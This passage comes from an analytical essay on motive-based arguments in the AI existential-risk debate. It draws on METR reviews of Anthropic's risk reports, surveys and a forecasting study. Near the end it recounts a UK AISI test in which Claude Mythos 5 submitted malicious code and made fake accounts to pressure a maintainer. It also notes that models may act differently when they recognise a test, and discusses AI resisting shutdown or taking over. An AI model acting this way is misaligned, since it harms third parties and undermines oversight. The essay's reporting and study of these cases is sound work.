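The profit explanation is weakest for people who leave AI companies. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. People who resign usually give up a salary and any shares they haven't yet earned, and accusing a former employer of irresponsibility doesn't help promote it. Coxon's resignation is therefore decent evidence of sincerity.

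Coxon's departure from Anthropic doesn't refute the cult charge, because sincere believers make sacrifices for false religions too. But if a critic attributes the departure to faith and would have attributed staying to greed, the departure doesn't support the critic's explanation either, since the critic would have had an explanation for either choice.

### Calling the argument theological

Critics can bring up religion without psychologizing. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, and almost all of the essay is about AI. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and they begin by saying that their critics think this will destroy the world.

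Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems alien preferences, much as evolution produced humans who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could shape brains only through the genome, which holds none of what a person learns in a lifetime. Training, they argue, adjusts every connection in an AI system directly, so its results should be more predictable. They add that the misbehavior Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as a chatbot praising Hitler, is ugly but recognizably human.

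They also dispute the claim that engineers will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. They argue that an AI system could be like Microsoft, too powerful to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world. If AI systems spend time in that middle range, engineers can find and fix faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

Barnett and colleagues call the book's method "more theology than science" only in their last section. They mean that it offers untestable claims about idealized beings, supported by parables and long chains of abstract reasoning, a charge that readers can check against the book. They also warn against dismissing the two as religious leaders. Their one lapse is a heading that accuses the two of using unfalsifiable theories "to mask their lack of evidence", which implies an intention that the essay never tries to establish.

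The replies were also about evidence and machines. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues, a commenter objected that they treated empirical evidence as the only kind that counts. Another reader argued that success with weak models doesn't remove the problem of the first model strong enough to win a fight with humanity. That seems to be the real disagreement, since the practice engineers get from gradual progress helps only if what they learn still holds for systems that could resist correction.

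### What a close group's agreement is worth

The word "cult" reflects a sensible worry. People who live, work and socialize together tend to come to the same opinions, and outsiders can mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Suppose a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and a reviewer is four times as likely to report it if it is real as if it isn't. One report raises the chance to about 31 percent. A second report from a reviewer who worked independently raises it to 64 percent. If the second reviewer defers to the first, the chance stays at 31 percent, no matter how many more reviewers do the same.

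METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The ties could bias METR in either direction. Friendship with Anthropic's staff might make its reviewers lenient, while mixing with people who fear AI might make them alarmist.

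The ties matter most where nobody else can check the work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers have to take METR's word for what that evidence showed, so they can reasonably ask about METR's ties.

### Rewriting the charge

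A critic who wanted to make Andreessen's charge within Arbital's rule could start from a METR review published in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

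The rewritten charge might go like this:

> Some people think that today's AI systems are likely to cause a catastrophe. I think they are wrong. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They couldn't rule out misalignment, so my argument doesn't extend to more capable models. If you disagree, I'd ask you to read their review before going on. Assuming I'm right, I will now psychologize. Some of the people who expect a catastrophe from today's systems spend most of their time with others who expect it too, and may be counting their friends' agreement as extra evidence. I don't know how many do this. I would drop this explanation if researchers outside those circles reached the same estimates from the same data.

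The new version omits the word "cult" because the critic has evidence of a close social circle but not of a cult. It also applies to far fewer people than Andreessen's version. Most of the prominent warnings are about systems more capable than today's, and the new version doesn't cover the people who give them. To include them, the critic would have to argue that later systems will be safe too, perhaps by using Barnett and colleagues' argument about gradual correction.

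Worried readers could reply that the models' limits may not last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

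## The "motivated skepticism" charge against people who doubt the danger

People who expect an AI catastrophe also explain why others don't. They say the doubters are protecting their salaries, can't bear the conclusion, assume that somebody would have noticed a real emergency, or want AI's benefits too much to look hard at its risks. This is usually called motivated skepticism, which means demanding more evidence for an unwelcome claim than for a welcome one. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky uses the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description of it, which is that people ask whether the evidence compels them to accept a conclusion they dislike, but only whether it allows them to accept one they like.

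### Trusting that somebody would have noticed

Just before "A final caution", Yudkowsky gives ten possible answers to a question people sometimes asked him: if a threat to humanity's existence is real, why aren't more people doing something about it? For example, people may be overconfident, may remember no past extinctions, or may have seen too many films in which the world is saved at the end. The tenth answer is that extinction is so unpleasant to think about that people search harder for arguments that the threat isn't real than for arguments that it is.

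He then adds bystander apathy, citing experiments in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room under a door. When people were alone, 75 percent reported it. When three unsuspecting people were together, somebody reported it only 38 percent of the time. When one unsuspecting person sat with two of the experimenters' confederates, who ignored the smoke, only 10 percent reported it, even as the room grew hazy.

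If three people were each as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. The usual explanation is partly that each person leaves the job to the others, and partly that each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky suggests that people who ask why nobody is acting on a threat may also be judging the danger by how others react.

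This list is mostly consistent with the warning that follows it. The question starts with "if", and nearly every answer contains "may", so readers can see that he is speculating from a premise they are free to reject. He doesn't name any opponents, and he is explaining inaction rather than disbelief. The chapter doesn't try to prove that AI is dangerous, but he refers readers to his chapter on AI in the same book.

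But he has little evidence that these explanations apply to any particular risk. Latané and Darley put smoke in the room every time, so their results can't show how often people who stay calm are in fact safe. Someone worried about an imaginary danger could ask the same question and give the same ten answers.

The experiments give us a reason to rely less on other people's calm. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a building is on fire, and that nobody raises the alarm when there is no fire. If the people inside would report a fire 98 percent of the time, their silence lowers the chance of one to about 0.2 percent. If they would report it only 38 percent of the time, their silence lowers the chance only to about 6 percent. Someone who dismissed a danger because everyone seemed calm should therefore worry more after learning about the experiments, but the silence can't raise the estimate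 above the original 10 percent.

This explanation fitted AI better in 2006 than it does now. As late as September 2025, Yudkowsky told Albergotti, in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025), that "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist". A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or sometimes far higher. Anyone who followed that news and still doubts the danger isn't doing so because everyone else is silent.

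### Salary and career

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Upton Sinclair's remark that a man who is paid not to understand something will find it hard to understand, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a review from the University of Texas. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the book's online supplement, they put OpenAI researchers' pay at six to seven figures.

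But if Sinclair's remark held here, people at AI companies would deny the danger, and many of them don't. The supplement quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization. It also quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need other explanations for these people. They think some researchers reason that somebody else will build the technology anyway, so they may as well be paid for it, but they consider this only part of the explanation. They also think the field has become used to extreme risks, that founders are too optimistic, and that some executives who talk about extinction don't really believe what they are saying. One executive said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the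 world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares hear no grief or horror in this remark, and they call this absence a "missing mood", a term they borrow from the economist Bryan Caplan.

They follow Arbital's rule fairly closely. They wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and they mark their speculation with "we suspect" and "our guess". They finish by saying that it doesn't matter how the executives excuse their actions. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they tell readers to compare the arguments of both sides and to treat explanations of the disagreement as "an afterthought". They ask for the same treatment from critics who call the warnings marketing, replying in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* that people should engage with arguments about AI "rather than arguments about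 the people standing nearby."

Their evidence about motives is weaker, and the best of it concerns timing. Some AI researchers now say that if they don't build superintelligence, China will. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people weren't saying this when OpenAI began, and that anyone who sincerely feared both outcomes would at least bring up a treaty. A reason someone thought of later can't have produced the original decision. But it can still be a sincere reason for staying, and many of today's employees joined long after the company began.

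The missing mood explanation is harder to test. If a researcher who denies the danger is said to be protecting a salary, and one who admits it is said not to really believe it, then nothing a researcher says can count against these explanations. Yudkowsky and Soares don't use both on the same person, but they do say that the people who genuinely understood the threat didn't start AI companies. This treats founding a company as proof of not understanding the threat, and rules out the possibility that a founder understood the risk and thought it worth taking.

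One of their arguments doesn't depend on psychology. Engineers generally design bridges so that the chance of a serious structural failure over fifty years is below 1 in 100,000. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe is ten thousand times higher. If Amodei's estimate is right, this comparison is alarming regardless of his mood.

The reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped did what "A final caution" warned against. They said they couldn't judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, and then endorsed the view that psychological factors were driving its developers "recklessly forward". Whether the developers are reckless depends on how dangerous the technology is, which the reviewers had said they couldn't judge.

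Shields's default is to psychologize people in powerful formal positions. If someone extended that default to the heads of AI companies, Amodei's motives would be a fairer subject than a junior engineer's.

### Dread

A post on LessWrong used invented characters to explain doubt about AI risk. Alan, a manager at a technology company, wants to move up in the company and buy his wife her dream house. Ada, a young researcher, skips her slides about extinction because the speakers before her sounded so confident. Joep, a respected scientist, tells a journalist that only fear-mongering Luddites worry about such things. His mother showed him no affection when he was a boy, and he learned to cope with whatever frightened him by denying it.

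The author acknowledged that there were rational arguments for doubting the danger but said they were outside the post's scope. That was honest, but the post offers no argument against the skeptics, which makes it Bulverism by Arbital's definition. Its characters are also invented, so they can't show that real skeptics have these motives. One of them, a podcast host, remains unconvinced because his co-host can't describe concretely how a catastrophe would happen. The post treats this as a psychological reason, but it is a complaint about the argument.

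Joep's story is the reverse of Valentine's suggestion that pain in infancy makes people fear AI. If an unhappy childhood can make someone either too frightened of AI or not frightened enough, knowing about it doesn't help us work out who is mistaken.

One commenter had better evidence because it was about their own thinking. They had once found the arguments for catastrophe pretty convincing and had no coherent reply, but resisted because the conclusion "just sounded silly". We should take this seriously as evidence about one former doubter, but we can't infer from it how many others are like that. People who have stopped worrying about AI might also give similar accounts of why they used to worry.

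### Wanting the benefits

Yudkowsky describes an experiment that supports the idea that hope can make people overlook risk. Finucane and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. Information that made the benefits seem larger also made the risks seem smaller, even though it had no logical connection to the risks. He thinks this once happened to him. When he first considered future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI, and AI gave him "not the least anxiety". He became worried after working through the problems in more detail, although he still expected about the same benefits.

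To show that a particular skeptic's doubt is motivated, an accuser would need to know how the skeptic reached their opinion. Showing that the skeptic hopes for AI's benefits isn't enough, because many people who warn about AI hope for them too.

A commenter in an online discussion of AI risk proposed that anyone who mentions motivated reasoning on one side should always mention it on the other. People who warn of doom may be loyal to their group or want to be proved right, but most of them also love technology and hope that AI will end disease and involuntary death. The commenter, who was worried about AI, felt a "huge temptation" to overrate arguments for safety, and concluded that motivated reasoning pushes people more strongly toward believing AI is safe than toward believing it is dangerous. Naming both sides' motives is fairer than naming one side's, but this comparison relies on one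 worried person's introspection, and a skeptic who did the same might reach the opposite conclusion.

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues also discuss both sides' motives in a 2026 essay about AI in general. They say that executives profit from hype, and that academics and artists accept weak arguments against AI because it threatens their livelihoods. They add that this doesn't refute the arguments, and then answer several. For instance, in reply to the claim that using chatbots wrecks the climate, they calculate that a year of heavy use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for about 14 tonnes a year. By Arbital's standard, these replies should have come first, because the essay describes critics as "lapping up weak arguments" well before readers can see whether the arguments are weak.

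### Skeptics who argue about the machines

Many skeptics have made arguments about the danger itself, and accusing them of bias doesn't answer those arguments. Quintin Pope, for example, wrote a long reply to Yudkowsky on LessWrong. He responded to Yudkowsky's comparison with the human taste for ice cream by arguing that people acquire the taste because they eat ice cream and find it rewarding, so developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. Pope granted that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned measures of reward without knowing exactly what those measures reward. A reader objected that Pope was in effect telling developers to use the true measure of good behavior, when the whole problem is that nobody has one.

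They also disagreed about whether AI developers should think like computer security engineers, who assume that an adversary is looking for flaws. Pope said that a training process isn't an adversary. The reader agreed, but pointed out that training might produce an adversarial system.

Pope did bring up Yudkowsky's record, citing a 2008 essay that seemed to dismiss neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. This is a fair point about how far to trust Yudkowsky's forecasts, and readers could check it against the essay without guessing at his motives. Several did, and disputed Pope's reading.

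Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separated skeptical arguments from the people who make them. They took three from the popular media, wrote each one out as numbered premises, and judged the premises.

The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Critics often add that this suits technology companies, which is a claim about motives. Swoboda and colleagues restate the argument as claims about effects, for example that talk of extinction leads politicians to concentrate on future systems. They found little evidence for this. California's governor, for example, had signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that the warnings are harmful, and they could still be true.

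Another argument is that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, so reducing those is enough. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the claim is trivial if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, and that otherwise some disasters might happen without one. The last argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI, for instance by turning it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could probably acquire resources and manipulate people once it existed. That reply assumes a very capable system, so it won't persuade skeptics who doubt that one is coming. One such skeptic is Newport, who argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI.

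### What studies of the disagreement found

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't in the spring of 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds.

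The skeptics and the worried group barely converged. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the cause of their disagreement. Learning the answer to the best question that could be settled by 2030 would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

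Some of the results don't fit well with the idea that skeptics are in denial. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause severe harm over the next thousand years was 30 percent, against 40 percent for the worried group, and many skeptics found their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high. But they expected the harm to come later, which may make it easier to live with. The two groups also started from different assumptions. The skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought more intelligent species often wipe out less intelligent ones.

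The skeptics also spent more time, with a median of 80 hours against 31. This could be a sign of open-mindedness, or of people's tendency to spend more time attacking arguments they dislike. Yudkowsky cites experiments by Taber and Lodge, who found this tendency in students reading arguments about gun control and affirmative action. We can't tell from the hours alone which was happening here.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people and got answers from 111, mostly academics. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If salaries were driving the doubt, people in industry should be more dismissive than academics. These are the average ratings, where AGI means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists:

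| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry respondents were more dismissive than academics on the first statement and less dismissive on the other three. With fewer than twenty industry respondents, these differences could easily be due to chance, and academics may have careers to protect too. Still, the survey does not clearly support the salary explanation.

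Field's own explanation is that many skeptics don't know the arguments. Instrumental convergence is the idea that avoiding shutdown and gathering resources help with almost any goal, and about 63 percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but in the body that figure is for people who knew it fairly well or better. People who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Skepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find an idea implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Respondents' opinions hardly changed after Field gave them short articles to read, mostly about the dangers of advanced technology.

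Neither study measured motives. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests investigating motivated cognition and personality, and Field guesses that some people may be defensive. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper that examines conversations on Lex Fridman's podcast, attributes the dispute over existential risk largely to different premises about causes.

The 2023 study suggests a fair test for both camps, because the participants said in advance what would change their views. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics said such a finding would make them more worried, and the worried group said its absence would make them less worried. If either group got the evidence it had asked for and then demanded something else, the other would have good reason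 to suspect a motive.

### Rewriting the charge

Sinclair's remark needs an argument in front of it before it can meet Arbital's rule. One possible target is the hope that a very capable AI will share human values. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care that killing all humans is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published relevant evidence in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). A critic might write:

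> Some people doubt the danger because they expect an AI that knows an action is harmful to avoid it. I think they are wrong to rely on this. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. The original test ran with safeguards against hacking switched off, and one model's behavior doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. I'd ask readers who disagree with me to read the institute's account before going on, because the rest is speculation about psychology that assumes I'm right. Some people who earn their living from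 AI may have checked this comforting idea less carefully than they would check bad news. I don't know how many. I would drop this explanation if people with no stake in AI believed the idea just as often.

This narrower version applies only to people who rely on one particular argument and have a financial reason to like it, so it doesn't apply to Pope's case or the superforecasters'. A skeptic could also answer it with evidence that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. The critic might respond that statements about being tested also appeared more often in those models' output, so the models might behave differently outside a test.

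Anthropic's reaction to the incident is hard to explain by financial motive. The company had more reason than anyone to play the incident down, yet in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) it called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".
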